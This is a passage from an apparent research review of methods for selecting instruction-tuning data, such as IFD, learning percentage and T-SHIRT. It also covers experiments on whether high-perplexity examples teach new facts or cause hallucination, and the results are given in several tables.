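|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 50.21 | 41.73 | 49 / 25 / 26 |
| 5% with highest IFD | 52.06 | 36.51 | – |
| 5% at random | 50.61 | 32.90 | 58 / 23 / 19 |
| 5% spread across clusters | 49.48 | 29.19 | 61 / 21 / 18 |
| 5% with lowest IFD | 50.77 | 34.83 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| 5% with highest conditional loss | 47.51 | 35.41 | 76 / 15 / 9 |

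The evaluators clearly preferred the model trained on high-IFD data to the models trained on every other subset. Against the model trained on examples with high conditional loss (high perplexity), they preferred the high-IFD model 76 times and the other 9 times. This comparison is the main evidence that dividing the conditional loss by the direct loss matters.

The benchmark results are less favourable to IFD. Training on IFD-selected data scored 1.85 points higher on average than training on the full data, but almost all of the gain came from ARC, where accuracy rose from 42.65% to 53.92%. Training on a random 5% of the data reached 53.52% on ARC, so most of that gain came from using less data rather than choosing better examples. Low-IFD training also did no worse than random selection on the benchmarks, even though people strongly preferred the high-IFD model's answers. Multiple-choice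 tests probably measure little of what people notice in a written answer.

MMLU accuracy fell from 41.73% to 36.51% on Alpaca and from 37.75% to 33.08% on WizardLM. High-IFD selection reduced accuracy less than random selection did, but the loss was still large for a broad test of knowledge. On Llama 2, the effect on MMLU depended on model size. With 5% of Alpaca, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 47.02% to 44.19%, while the 13-billion-parameter model's rose from 54.05% to 55.65%. With 10%, the smaller model scored 46.64%. On AlpacaEval, the 5% subset raised the smaller model's win rate from 27.75 to 36.78 and the larger model's from 35.00 to 46.82.

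### Which examples score high

Li and colleagues extracted the main verb and its object from each Alpaca instruction. The most common pairs in the top 5% by IFD were "write story" (119 instructions), "generate story" (98), "generate list" (66) and "explain concept" (48). In the bottom 5%, they were "rewrite sentence" (155), "edit sentence" (89), "change sentence" (37) and "classify sentence" (36). ChatGPT rated a sample of the high-scoring instructions as broader, deeper and more complex, and the low-scoring ones as simpler and clearer.

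They take this as evidence that IFD finds the instructions that demand creativity and understanding. However, the score would show the same pattern even if the model were already good at writing stories. A request for a story leaves most of the wording open, so it can't reduce the loss much, whereas a request to correct a sentence determines nearly every word of the answer. IFD therefore partly measures how open-ended a task is, as well as what the model has left to learn.

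The score also doesn't fully separate the causes of high perplexity. A name chosen for a story, an unfamiliar style and a fact the model has never seen all stay hard to predict after the instruction, so they push the score towards 1. Selecting by the score mainly removes responses that are hard to predict on their own but easy to predict once the model has read the instruction, such as "Frustration".

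The threshold of 1 is meant to catch mismatched pairs, but the method ranks examples just below it highest. If a request for a translation is paired with a fluent recipe, the model can predict most of the recipe from its opening lines, and the instruction will change the loss very little. The pair could score 1.01 and be discarded, or score 0.99 and rank near the top of the dataset.

The narrow choice of tasks weakened the models in maths and coding. The model trained on 5% of Alpaca matched or beat the full-data model in most categories of the test questions except these two. The WizardLM model lost 71% of its coding comparisons on one test set and won none. That set has only 80 questions in nine categories, so each figure depends on a few answers, but Li and colleagues saw the weakness on both datasets and suggest that a 7-billion-parameter model needs more examples of these tasks. They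 also plotted the instructions on a map that places similar ones together, and the high- and low-scoring examples formed clearly separate regions. They say this challenges the idea that a good subset should cover the whole dataset.

### Scoring with GPT-2

In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues also dropped the pre-experienced model. They computed IFD with an unmodified GPT-2 and fine-tuned Llama 2 on the selected examples. Scoring Alpaca took 8 minutes instead of 161.

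Small and large models rank examples about as similarly by IFD as by perplexity. The rank correlation between the IFD scores of GPT-2 and Llama 2 was 0.68 on Alpaca, 0.79 on Alpaca-GPT4 (the Alpaca instructions with answers by GPT-4) and 0.80 on WizardLM. For GPT-Neo, a newer model with 1.3 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.89. Li and colleagues suggest that the rankings are similar because small and large models learn from similar text.

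The agreement is weaker at the top of the ranking, where selection happens. GPT-2 and Llama 2 shared 28% of their top 5% on Alpaca, 24% on Alpaca-GPT4 and 42% on WizardLM. This is far above the roughly 5% that two random subsets would share, but most of the selected examples still differed. With a budget of 15%, the overlap rose to between 49% and 61%.

The Instruction-Following Difficulty experiments compared selection rules by training Llama 2 7B on subsets of Alpaca. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses to 218 test instructions with those of the model trained on the full dataset. The table gives the winning scores.

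| Rule for choosing examples | 5% of the data | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.936 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| Spread across clusters | 0.927 | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | 0.261 | 0.569 | 0.610 |
| IFD under GPT-2 | 1.133 | 1.101 | 1.193 |
| IFD under Llama 2 7B | 1.303 | 1.330 | 1.294 |

The model trained on data selected by plain perplexity scored 0.261 on 218 instructions, which means that it lost about 161 more comparisons than it won. The rule favours short answers, so the model had probably learned to give short or strange ones, and the judge's criteria included the level of detail.

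The gap between IFD and random selection is much smaller than the gap between IFD and plain perplexity. At 5%, GPT-2's selection won about 29 more comparisons than it lost, while the random subset lost about 14 more than it won. Scores also varied a lot between budgets. With GPT-2-large as the scorer, for example, they were 1.165, 1.046 and 1.193, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The advantage of scoring with Llama 2 itself looks real, because it held at all three budgets and in a direct comparison between the two selections.

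Selecting data by IFD helped less when the data were already good. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the 5% subset had a winning score of 1.014 on Alpaca-GPT4, compared with 1.133 on Alpaca. Human evaluators compared models trained on the subsets with models trained on the full data. The Alpaca subset had 50 wins, 18 ties and 32 losses, and the Alpaca-GPT4 subset had 49 wins, 5 ties and 46 losses. This is consistent with the view that much of the benefit on Alpaca came from avoiding poor answers.

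The effect on MMLU again depended on the size of the model. With 5% of the data, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 47.02% to 45.21% on Alpaca and from 47.89% to 46.80% on Alpaca-GPT4. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 54.05% to 55.79% on Alpaca and from 54.84% to 55.78% on Alpaca-GPT4.

Li and colleagues also tried to restore coverage of the dataset by taking the top 20% of examples by IFD and then choosing a representative tenth of those, which left 1,040 examples, or 2% of the dataset. Models trained on these examples roughly matched models trained on the full data, with winning scores of 1.028 on Alpaca and 1.078 on Alpaca-GPT4.

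### Learning percentage

IFD looks at a model at one moment. Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, instead define a hard example as one that the model learns late. They fine-tune a model on the full dataset and record each example's perplexity along the way. If $P_0$ is the perplexity before training, $P_1$ the perplexity after one pass and $P_n$ the perplexity at the end, the learning percentage after the first pass is

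$$LP(1) = \frac{P_0 - P_1}{P_0 - P_n}$$

If an example's perplexity falls from 10 to 6 in the first pass and ends at 2, its learning percentage is 0.5. Low values mean most of the learning came later, and the method keeps these examples. To preserve variety, it sorts the dataset into clusters and takes the same share from each.

Computing $P_n$ requires a full training run, so Mekala and colleagues also propose an approximation that divides by $P_0$ and needs only one pass. However, suppose the model already predicts an example well, and its perplexity falls only from 1.10 to 1.08 because it was already near its minimum. The approximate score is 0.02, against 0.4 for the example above, so the method ranks the familiar example as much harder.

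They tested OPT and Llama 2 models on Alpaca and on Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by people. They split each dataset into thirds by learning percentage, trained a model on each third, and had GPT-3.5 compare its answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions with those of a model trained on the full dataset. Models trained on the hardest third beat those trained on the full dataset in every case. For the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT on Dolly, the hardest third's win rate was 10 points above the middle third's and 23 points above the easiest third's. The easiest third did worse than a random third drawn from the same clusters.

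Training on the 10% of the data chosen by the approximate score won between 53.8% and 59.1% of comparisons against that clustered random baseline, a consistent but modest advantage. In a nearly even human evaluation, ten students preferred the model trained on 5% of Alpaca 58 times and the full-data model 50 times, with 42 ties.

The scores also transferred between models. When the 13-billion-parameter OPT was trained on data selected by a 350-million-parameter model, its average win rate was only 1.4 points lower than when it was trained on data selected using its own scores. Larger models also needed less data. The 13-billion-parameter OPT trained on 3% of Alpaca beat the same model trained on the full dataset.

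Mekala and colleagues then read 250 of the hardest 1% of Alpaca examples. The responses averaged 547 characters, about twice the dataset's average of 270. Six of the 250 examples (2.4%) were faulty, including one that asked for a "feature vector" of a sentence and got a meaningless string of ones and zeros. A cleaned version of Alpaca had removed only 0.47% of the whole dataset. The method therefore selected bad examples at about five times the overall rate, as the theory of noisy hard examples predicts, but they were rare enough that training on the subset still worked.

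### Choosing between versions of an example

IFD can also help decide which version of an example to keep. In *Selective Reflection-Tuning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a stronger "teacher" model such as ChatGPT criticises and rewrites an instruction. The "student", the model to be fine-tuned, scores the old and new pairs, and the method keeps the one with the higher IFD. The teacher then rewrites the response, and the method keeps the version with the lower *reversed* IFD, which is the perplexity of the instruction given the response, divided by the perplexity of the instruction alone.

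A high IFD is meant to identify difficult examples, and a low reversed IFD is meant to identify feasible ones, where the student model can relate the response to the request. The two criteria are closely related because, in probability theory, the mutual information between two texts is the same in both directions. If it is 30 nats for a pair with a 300-token response and a 15-token instruction, the IFD is $e^{-30/300} = 0.90$ and the reversed IFD is $e^{-30/15} = 0.14$. A long response to a short instruction therefore tends to meet both criteria. The symmetry is only approximate for a real language model, which is given the two directions in different formats, but length could still partly explain which examples the method selects.

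A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the rewritten WizardLM data beat the original WizardLM model with a winning score of 1.560. In 108 human comparisons, people preferred the new model's answers in 57 and the original's in 28, with 23 ties. On AlpacaEval, a model trained on 926 examples selected by IFD from the rewritten data had a win rate of 74.29%, against 83.21% for one trained on all 46,325.

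Most of the improvement came from the rewriting. Li and colleagues compared their final model with versions that used the same teacher but chose between the old and new examples differently. The final model's winning score was 1.174 against random choice, 1.041 against choice by perplexity and 1.023 (58 wins, 107 ties and 53 losses) against choice by IFD alone. Plain perplexity did very badly at choosing examples from Alpaca, but it was almost as good as IFD at choosing between two versions of one example, because when the task stays the same, selecting by perplexity can no longer fill the training set with odd tasks and one-word answers.

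### Scoring individual tokens

Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, identified two weaknesses in IFD. They use the 2024 formula, which they rewrite as

$$\text{IFD} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Delta_t\right)$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the log-probability of token $t$ with the instruction minus its log-probability without it. The first weakness is that many tokens have a $\Delta_t$ of almost zero. After "famous scientist Albert", a model will predict "Einstein" whatever the instruction was. In Alpaca-GPT4, about 22% of response tokens changed by 0.01 or less when GPT-2 computed the scores, and about 28% did so under two larger models. If every token in a response had a $\Delta_t$ of 0.01, the IFD would be 0.99. The method would rank the example near the top, even though no token in it depends on the instruction.

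Their revised score, selective IFD, ranks all the response tokens in the dataset by the absolute value of $\Delta_t$ and averages over only the top 50% or 75%. These are the tokens whose probability the instruction changes most, in either direction.

The other weakness is that small changes of wording can change the score sharply. Replacing "average" with "mean" in an instruction that asked for the average of four numbers lowered both IFD and selective IFD. To find examples with stable scores, Fu and colleagues add random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens, recompute the score 30 times, and take the mean and variance. They select the examples with the highest mean, twice as many as they need, and then keep the half with the lowest variance.

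Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were fine-tuned on 5% of Alpaca-GPT4. The results are averaged over eight benchmarks, except in the last two columns, which leave out GSM8K. These figures were calculated from the paper's individual results.

| Training data | Llama 3.1, all eight | Qwen 2.5, all eight | Llama 3.1, without GSM8K | Qwen 2.5, without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 42.99 | 49.70 | 44.75 | 52.07 |
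| Highest IFD | 46.94 | 56.81 | 46.26 | 52.57 |
| T-SHIRT, 75% of tokens | 47.71 | 57.52 | 46.85 | 53.28 |
| All of Alpaca-GPT4 | 42.23 | 52.50 | 43.58 | 48.98 |

T-SHIRT improved on ordinary IFD by about 0.7 to 0.8 points. Both were well ahead of random selection on the full average, but much of the difference comes from GSM8K, where Qwen scored 33.13% after training on the random subset and 86.50% after training on the high-IFD subset. Without GSM8K, IFD's lead over random selection shrinks from 7.1 points to 0.5 for Qwen and from 4.0 to 1.5 for Llama. Qwen's scores on the other tests barely changed, so its drop on GSM8K may reflect how the model writes out its solutions more than a general loss of ability. Selecting the longest responses came within about 0.1 points of IFD on both models' full averages.

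The gap also narrowed on better data. Fu and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from Magpie, a set of 300,000 that its creators had already filtered from a million. Qwen's average over the six benchmarks with fixed answers was 69.21 when trained on examples selected by T-SHIRT, 68.96 when they were selected by IFD and 68.26 when they were the ones with the longest responses.

### IFD in 2026

In 2026 researchers were using IFD both as a component of larger methods and as a baseline. *Quality over Quantity* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to training data for Verilog, a language engineers use to design chips. To remove faulty examples before scoring, the researchers had GPT-4o write a test for each of about 27,000 programs and ran each program against its test in a simulator. They scored the programs that passed, using a briefly trained model and the 2023 formula, and discarded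 those with an IFD of 1 or more. They then grouped the rest by code structure and the wording of the request, and took the examples with the highest IFD from each group in proportion to its size.

Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 37.20% of problems at the first attempt after training on the full dataset and 44.08% after training on the selected 20–25%. Across three models and three benchmarks, the method beat the best rival selection method by a relative 1.4% to 8%. These results support the whole pipeline and not IFD alone. Still, it is sensible to test the code before scoring its difficulty, because testing removes many wrong answers that might otherwise be selected for their high hardness scores.

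Han and Huang use IFD to build a competing score that rates an example by how much it helps with related ones. For each candidate, they find related instructions, sort them into clusters, and use a separate model to pick the most complex one from each cluster. They put the candidate in the prompt as a demonstration and measure how much the IFD of each related example drops. A drop counts for more when the related instruction is less similar to the candidate. A final filter skips candidates that closely resemble ones already chosen.

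In their pairwise tests, GPT-4.1-mini compared models trained on 10% of the data with models trained on all of it. IFD was the strongest of the four rival methods.

| Dataset | Model | IFD | In-context influence | In-context influence without the final similarity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.198 | 1.215 | 1.155 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | Mistral 7B | 1.248 | 1.261 | 1.198 |
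| WizardLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.186 | 1.169 | 1.154 |
| WizardLM | Mistral 7B | 1.294 | 1.308 | 1.239 |

The new method beat IFD in three of the four cases, by no more than 0.017. Without the similarity filter, it lost to IFD in all four, so its small advantage depended on coverage and not on the influence score alone. The first IFD experiments showed MMLU losses, but here the model trained on high-IFD examples scored higher on MMLU than the full-data model in all four settings. IFD still hurt some skills. Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 40.90% to 35.52% on BBH with Alpaca-GPT4 data, and from 55.42% to 50.64% on GSM8K with WizardLM data.

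Their main objection to IFD is that hard examples are not necessarily helpful. They ranked each dataset by IFD and by unweighted influence. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 10.1% of their examples on Alpaca-GPT4 and 14.4% on WizardLM, compared with the 10% expected if the rankings were unrelated. Over the full datasets, the rank correlations were 0.39 and 0.26. These correlations are positive, although the abstract describes the relationship as negative. Harder examples are somewhat more useful as demonstrations on average, but the hardest tenth are little more likely than other examples to be in the most useful tenth.

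## Tests of whether hard examples teach new knowledge

Hard examples might help because they contain things the model doesn't know yet. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, credit "researchers" with the idea that high perplexity marks challenging data, which can teach a model new knowledge, but they give no citation for it. The sentences just before it cite Mekala and colleagues on learning percentage and Li and colleagues on IFD, though neither paper makes this argument.

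Mekala and colleagues reason that neural networks tend to fit easy examples first and hard ones later, and cite earlier research which found that ambiguous and hard examples were enough for a model to generalise well. Li and colleagues designed IFD on the view that pretraining has already supplied most of the knowledge, which is nearly the reverse of the new-knowledge hypothesis. They suggest that demanding tasks such as storytelling help because they make a model rearrange and use knowledge it already has, though they say their evidence supports this only partly. In their 2024 paper, Ren and colleagues cited the same two works for using perplexity as a measure of difficulty and did not mention new knowledge. The new-knowledge claim seems to have been added in the 2025 summary.

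The hypothesis is still worth testing, because the theoretical case for hard examples is strongest for unknown facts. It holds only if fine-tuning can teach facts usefully and high-perplexity examples contain more new facts than others. Researchers have studied fine-tuning on new facts closely, but have done much less to check whether high-perplexity examples contain more of them.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

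In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment using short factual questions from a dataset derived from Wikidata. They asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, each question with 10 different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same kind. For each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

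| Category | The model's answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is right with every prompt | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer is right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | The most likely answer is never right, but a sampled one sometimes is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
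| Unknown | No answer is ever right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

About a third of the 81,700 training questions were unknown to the model. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned it on 6,142 examples each time and varied the share of unknown ones from none to all. The test questions concerned other people, places and works, so the training examples could not supply the answers. A drop in test accuracy therefore meant that the model was giving wrong answers about facts it could previously recall, which they call hallucination.

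The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to the accuracy of a model stopped at that point. After 50 passes, when the model had memorised all the training examples, the unknown ones lowered test accuracy, and more of them lowered it further.

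A linear regression across all the runs estimated the size of this effect. Test accuracy fell by 0.83 points for each additional tenth of the training set that consisted of learned unknown facts, and rose by 0.73 points for each additional tenth that consisted of learned known facts. The same pattern appeared, at less than half the size, on seven kinds of question absent from training, so learning where obscure places are located, for example, made the model slightly worse at saying who founded a company.

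They also trained on one category at a time, which gave the following accuracies in per cent.

| Training examples | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known test facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |
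| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 |

A model trained on unknown facts until it had memorised them forgot nearly half of the facts it had known best. The best training examples were facts it could recall only some of the time, and training on them taught it to recall similar facts more reliably.

The four categories in this experiment are close to a ranking by conditional perplexity, because the answers are so short that the chance of sampling a right answer roughly tracks the probability the model gives the correct one. On this task, a rule that kept the highest-perplexity examples would mostly have kept unknown facts, which were the worst of the four choices. The result therefore fits the mid-range argument better than the argument for high perplexity. It may not carry over to long answers, where most of the tokens have nothing to do with the fact.

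Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half unknown examples and replaced the answers to those examples with "I don't know". The model's accuracy on the questions it answered was then 61.8% at both stopping points. With the original answers, accuracy had been 43.0% at the first stopping point and 38.8% at the second. However, the model trained on the relabelled data declined more than 40% of the questions, so it gave fewer correct answers in total.

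### What a model learns from a fact it cannot learn

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model can't connect training examples to its existing knowledge, it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer such questions usually get. They argue that it then gives this "blind guess" whenever it is asked an unfamiliar question.

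They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions. They measured unfamiliarity by the pretrained model's loss on the correct answer, which in effect sorted the questions by conditional perplexity. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the other, the familiar questions kept this spread, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models answered familiar test questions sensibly. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first set drifted towards an even guess among the four letters, and the model trained on the second drifted towards an even split between B and C.

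The same pattern appeared with trivia questions. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions later gave that answer mainly to other unfamiliar questions. A model trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random, gave that answer regardless of familiarity.

This matters for any method that treats a fall in perplexity as learning. If the correct letters are evenly spread across four options, a model that knows none of the answers can't get below a perplexity of 4 on them. If the correct letters are all B or C, the model can get down to 2 by learning that pattern alone.

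### Adding facts without losing others

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can add knowledge without most of the damage to existing knowledge that made it look like a poor method in the 2024 experiments. The researchers repeated the earlier design with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned 94.6% of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of training, accuracy on the held-out facts stayed at about 96%.

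Their remedy is self-distillation. They train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and freeze a copy. They then train on everything, with a penalty (a KL divergence) for moving away from the frozen copy's predictions. Accuracy on the held-out facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts as before. Updating only the model's attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

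Self-distillation also reduced the loss of factual accuracy on ordinary instruction data. After standard fine-tuning on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below the best level of any run, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation. Self-distillation also had a slightly higher win rate on AlpacaEval, at 52.3% against 50.5%. Compared with the base model, though, standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points, a modest loss in a realistic setting.

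Kaplan and colleagues then looked for the cause by training the model on invented facts that placed made-up locations in real countries. Some locations had plausible names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes. The model learned all of the facts. Learning a million facts with plausible names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million with codes lowered it by at most 4. With 10,000 facts, the loss rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the invented names became more similar to real ones in the model's internal representations.

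To explain this, they treat the model's store of facts as a table that pairs a representation of each subject with its answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject by

$$\underbrace{\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar{u}\rangle}_{\text{answer}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\rho}_{\text{overlap}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the vectors for answer $y$ and the new answer, $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and $\rho$ measures how similarly the model represents the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece because the model represents Bergadena and Milan alike. A code pushes just as hard, but its overlap with Milan is small.

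The answer term is large when the model assigned the answer a low probability, which roughly corresponds to a high loss. Perplexity does not measure the overlap term, so two new facts with equally surprising answers can do very different amounts of harm. A score over the whole text would probably predict harm even less well, because it would rank the harmless random codes as harder than the plausible names.

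Researchers disagree somewhat about the mechanism. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that models learn a habit of answering without grounds, which would explain why the damage spread to unrelated kinds of question. Such a habit should not depend on how the new places are named, so the experiment with codes is evidence against it as the full explanation. Kang and colleagues mostly explain a different error, made-up answers to questions whose answers the model never knew, and both effects could occur together. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also describes an experiment in which newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

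### New facts inside ordinary responses

Because instruction data rarely consists of one-line facts, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested whether a model already knew the individual claims within real responses. They took 3,468 examples from Open Assistant, a crowd-written dataset, and had a stronger model split each response into claims and write five questions about every claim that required knowledge. Qwen3 4B, the base model, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. By this test, the model already knew 79.4% of the claims.

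They then trained on rewritten responses to the same prompts, changing only the share of known claims. Every training set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The models described 500 entities of many kinds and wrote biographies of 500 people, and an automatic fact-checker judged each claim.

| Known claims in the training responses | Supported claims, mixed entities | Supported claims, biographies | Biographies refused | Number of supported claims in biographies |
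|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 214 | 2,679 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 13 | 4,268 |
| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 4 | 3,680 |

Training only on known claims made the models more accurate but less informative, partly because they declined to write about obscure people. Accuracy was almost the same with half unknown claims as with all unknown claims, so the harm does not simply grow with the number of new facts. The responses with more known claims were also longer, and the experiment did not control for length.

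Removing the unknown claims from the whole dataset lowered the average score on four tests of other abilities (coding, maths, instruction following and truthfulness) from 69.8 to 68.9. This result is stronger evidence about the new-knowledge hypothesis, because the drop should have been larger if new facts were what a model mainly gained from instruction data.

Becker and colleagues also tested an earlier method that removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability, which is close to using perplexity to detect what the model knows. This raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36.0% to 45.1%, while their own questioning method reached 56.2%. Part of that lead came from refusals. The model trained with their method declined to write 252 biographies, and the model trained with the earlier method declined 3. Low probability is evidently some indication of what a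 model doesn't know, at least when measured on single claims.

### Why perplexity is a weak detector of new facts

Scoring a whole response dilutes that information. Suppose three tokens of a 100-token biography name an unfamiliar birthplace and have a loss of 6 each, while the other 97 have a loss of 0.3 each. The biography's perplexity is 1.60, compared with 1.35 if the birthplace were as predictable as the rest. A story with no facts and a loss of 1 per token has a perplexity of 2.72, so a rule that keeps hard examples would choose the story first.

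Wording can also affect perplexity more than whether the model knows the answer. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 answer grade-school maths questions and then paraphrase its own answers. Under Mistral 7B, the lower-perplexity versions averaged 2.20 and the higher-perplexity versions 5.58, although the meaning was the same. In *R-Tuning* (2023), the questions that a 3-billion-parameter model answered correctly had an average perplexity of 57.92, and those it got wrong averaged 63.08, a gap of 9%. That experiment scored the questions and not the answers, so it probably understates the difference that an answer-based score could detect.

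*D3* (2025) corrects for open-ended wording by giving less weight to tokens where the model is uncertain, because such tokens often have many valid alternatives. But a model that doesn't know where someone was born is usually uncertain too, so this correction would also give less weight to many new facts. The MMLU results for IFD, which fell for smaller models and rose for larger ones, also can't show whether hard examples teach new knowledge, since nobody measured which MMLU facts were in the selected examples.

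### What a direct test would need

A direct test would vary knowledge and perplexity independently. Researchers could write responses around facts that the target model either knows or doesn't know, and write each response in both a familiar and an unfamiliar wording. The four resulting training sets should contain only correct facts and match in topic, length and number of claims. If hard examples help by teaching new knowledge, the sets with unknown facts should produce better models than those with known facts in either wording, and unfamiliar wording alone should not help.

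The tests would then need to measure whether the models can recall the new facts when asked in different words, whether they still recall old ones, and how well they follow instructions compared with a model trained on random examples. Training length would also have to vary. In the experiments on short questions, unknown facts were neutral early in training and harmful later, so testing at a single stopping point could suggest either effect.

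Becker and colleagues released their claims and the base model's answers to questions about them, so another test is already possible without training a model. Someone could score the same responses by perplexity and by IFD, then check whether the highest-ranked ones contain more unknown claims than a random sample does.

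## Experiments that keep the question and change the answer

Rewording an answer can more than double its perplexity without changing its meaning, as Ren and colleagues showed with paraphrased maths solutions. Several groups have therefore compared different answers to the same questions, which stops a selection rule from changing the mix of topics and tasks. Most found that a model learns better from answers to which it already assigns a high probability. This need not contradict the case for hard examples, because the IFD experiments mostly chose between questions rather than answers.

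### Human answers and model-written answers

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, on five datasets with worked human answers: GSM8K, the algebra part of MATH, ECQA (commonsense questions with explanations), and the programming datasets MBPP and HumanEval. They used at most 1,000 questions from each and trained on answers from humans, GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. On the trained task, GPT-4's answers gave better results than the human ones in all ten combinations of model and dataset, and Claude's did in nine. The table shows Mistral's accuracy in per cent.

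| Answers used for training | GSM8K | MATH algebra | ECQA | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 41.3 | 18.5 | 50.4 | – | – |
| Human | 43.4 | 20.6 | 68.0 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4 | 59.7 | 30.2 | 72.2 | 35.4 | 36.6 |
| Claude 3.5 | 58.6 | 27.7 | 71.4 | 37.0 | 37.2 |

Training on a thousand GPT-4 solutions to GSM8K problems raised Mistral's accuracy by 18 points, compared with 2 points for a thousand human solutions to the same problems. The human answers had the highest perplexity under both target models. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found the same order on general questions. Under the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the median perplexity was 1.32 for the model's own answers, 2.60 for answers by other models of similar size and 7.04 for human answers.

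Besides familiarity, the gap could be due to GPT-4 explaining more than most human annotators do. To separate the two causes, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 write two kinds of longer answers, one working step by step in its own style and the other expanding the human solution step by step in the human style. On GSM8K, Mistral reached 59.7% accuracy with GPT-4's plain answers, which averaged 180 tokens. It reached 57.4% with the step-by-step answers, which averaged 283 tokens, and 50.6% with the expanded human solutions, which averaged 315. The order was the same on algebra, with 30.2% for the plain answers, 23.9% for the step-by-step answers and 22.3% for the expanded human solutions.

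Extra detail therefore can't explain why GPT-4's answers worked better. The two longer versions are similar in length, and the one in GPT-4's own style did better in five of the six comparisons across both target models. Still, the styles may differ in clarity as well as familiarity.

### Two wordings of one answer

The paraphrase experiment comes closer to isolating familiarity because it compares a lower-perplexity and a higher-perplexity wording of each teacher's answers. The table gives GSM8K accuracy, with the average perplexity of the training answers in brackets.

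| Teacher and target model | Lower-perplexity answers | Higher-perplexity answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Mistral 7B | 60.0% (2.20) | 54.7% (5.58) |
| Claude 3.5, Mistral 7B | 58.6% (2.36) | 49.4% (5.96) |
| GPT-4, Llama 2 13B | 42.4% (2.21) | 38.0% (4.19) |
| Claude 3.5, Llama 2 13B | 43.3% (2.04) | 32.6% (3.36) |

Training on the lower-perplexity answers gave higher accuracy in all 12 comparisons on GSM8K, algebra and ECQA. The margin was 1.6 to 7.2 points on algebra and 0.1 to 5.9 on ECQA. A larger perplexity gap did not reliably mean a larger accuracy gap. Llama 2 lost the most accuracy, 10.7 points, where the perplexities were closest.

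The design may not separate perplexity from answer quality. For Claude, the accuracies in the lower-perplexity condition are identical to those in the earlier test of its direct answers, on all three datasets and for both target models. The lower-perplexity set was therefore probably the first draft, and the higher-perplexity set the paraphrase. A teacher may write less clearly or make new mistakes when paraphrasing, and either would also lower accuracy.

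A further experiment tested whether the benefit depends on a strong teacher. Mistral rewrote the human answers in its own style, and Ren and colleagues kept only the rewrites that still reached the right result. These were 74% of the rewrites for GSM8K, 91% for ECQA and 24% for algebra. Training on them gave 51.0% accuracy on GSM8K, against 43.4% for all the original human answers. On algebra, the 240 rewrites they kept gave 19.6%, and the human answers to the same 240 questions gave 17.4%.

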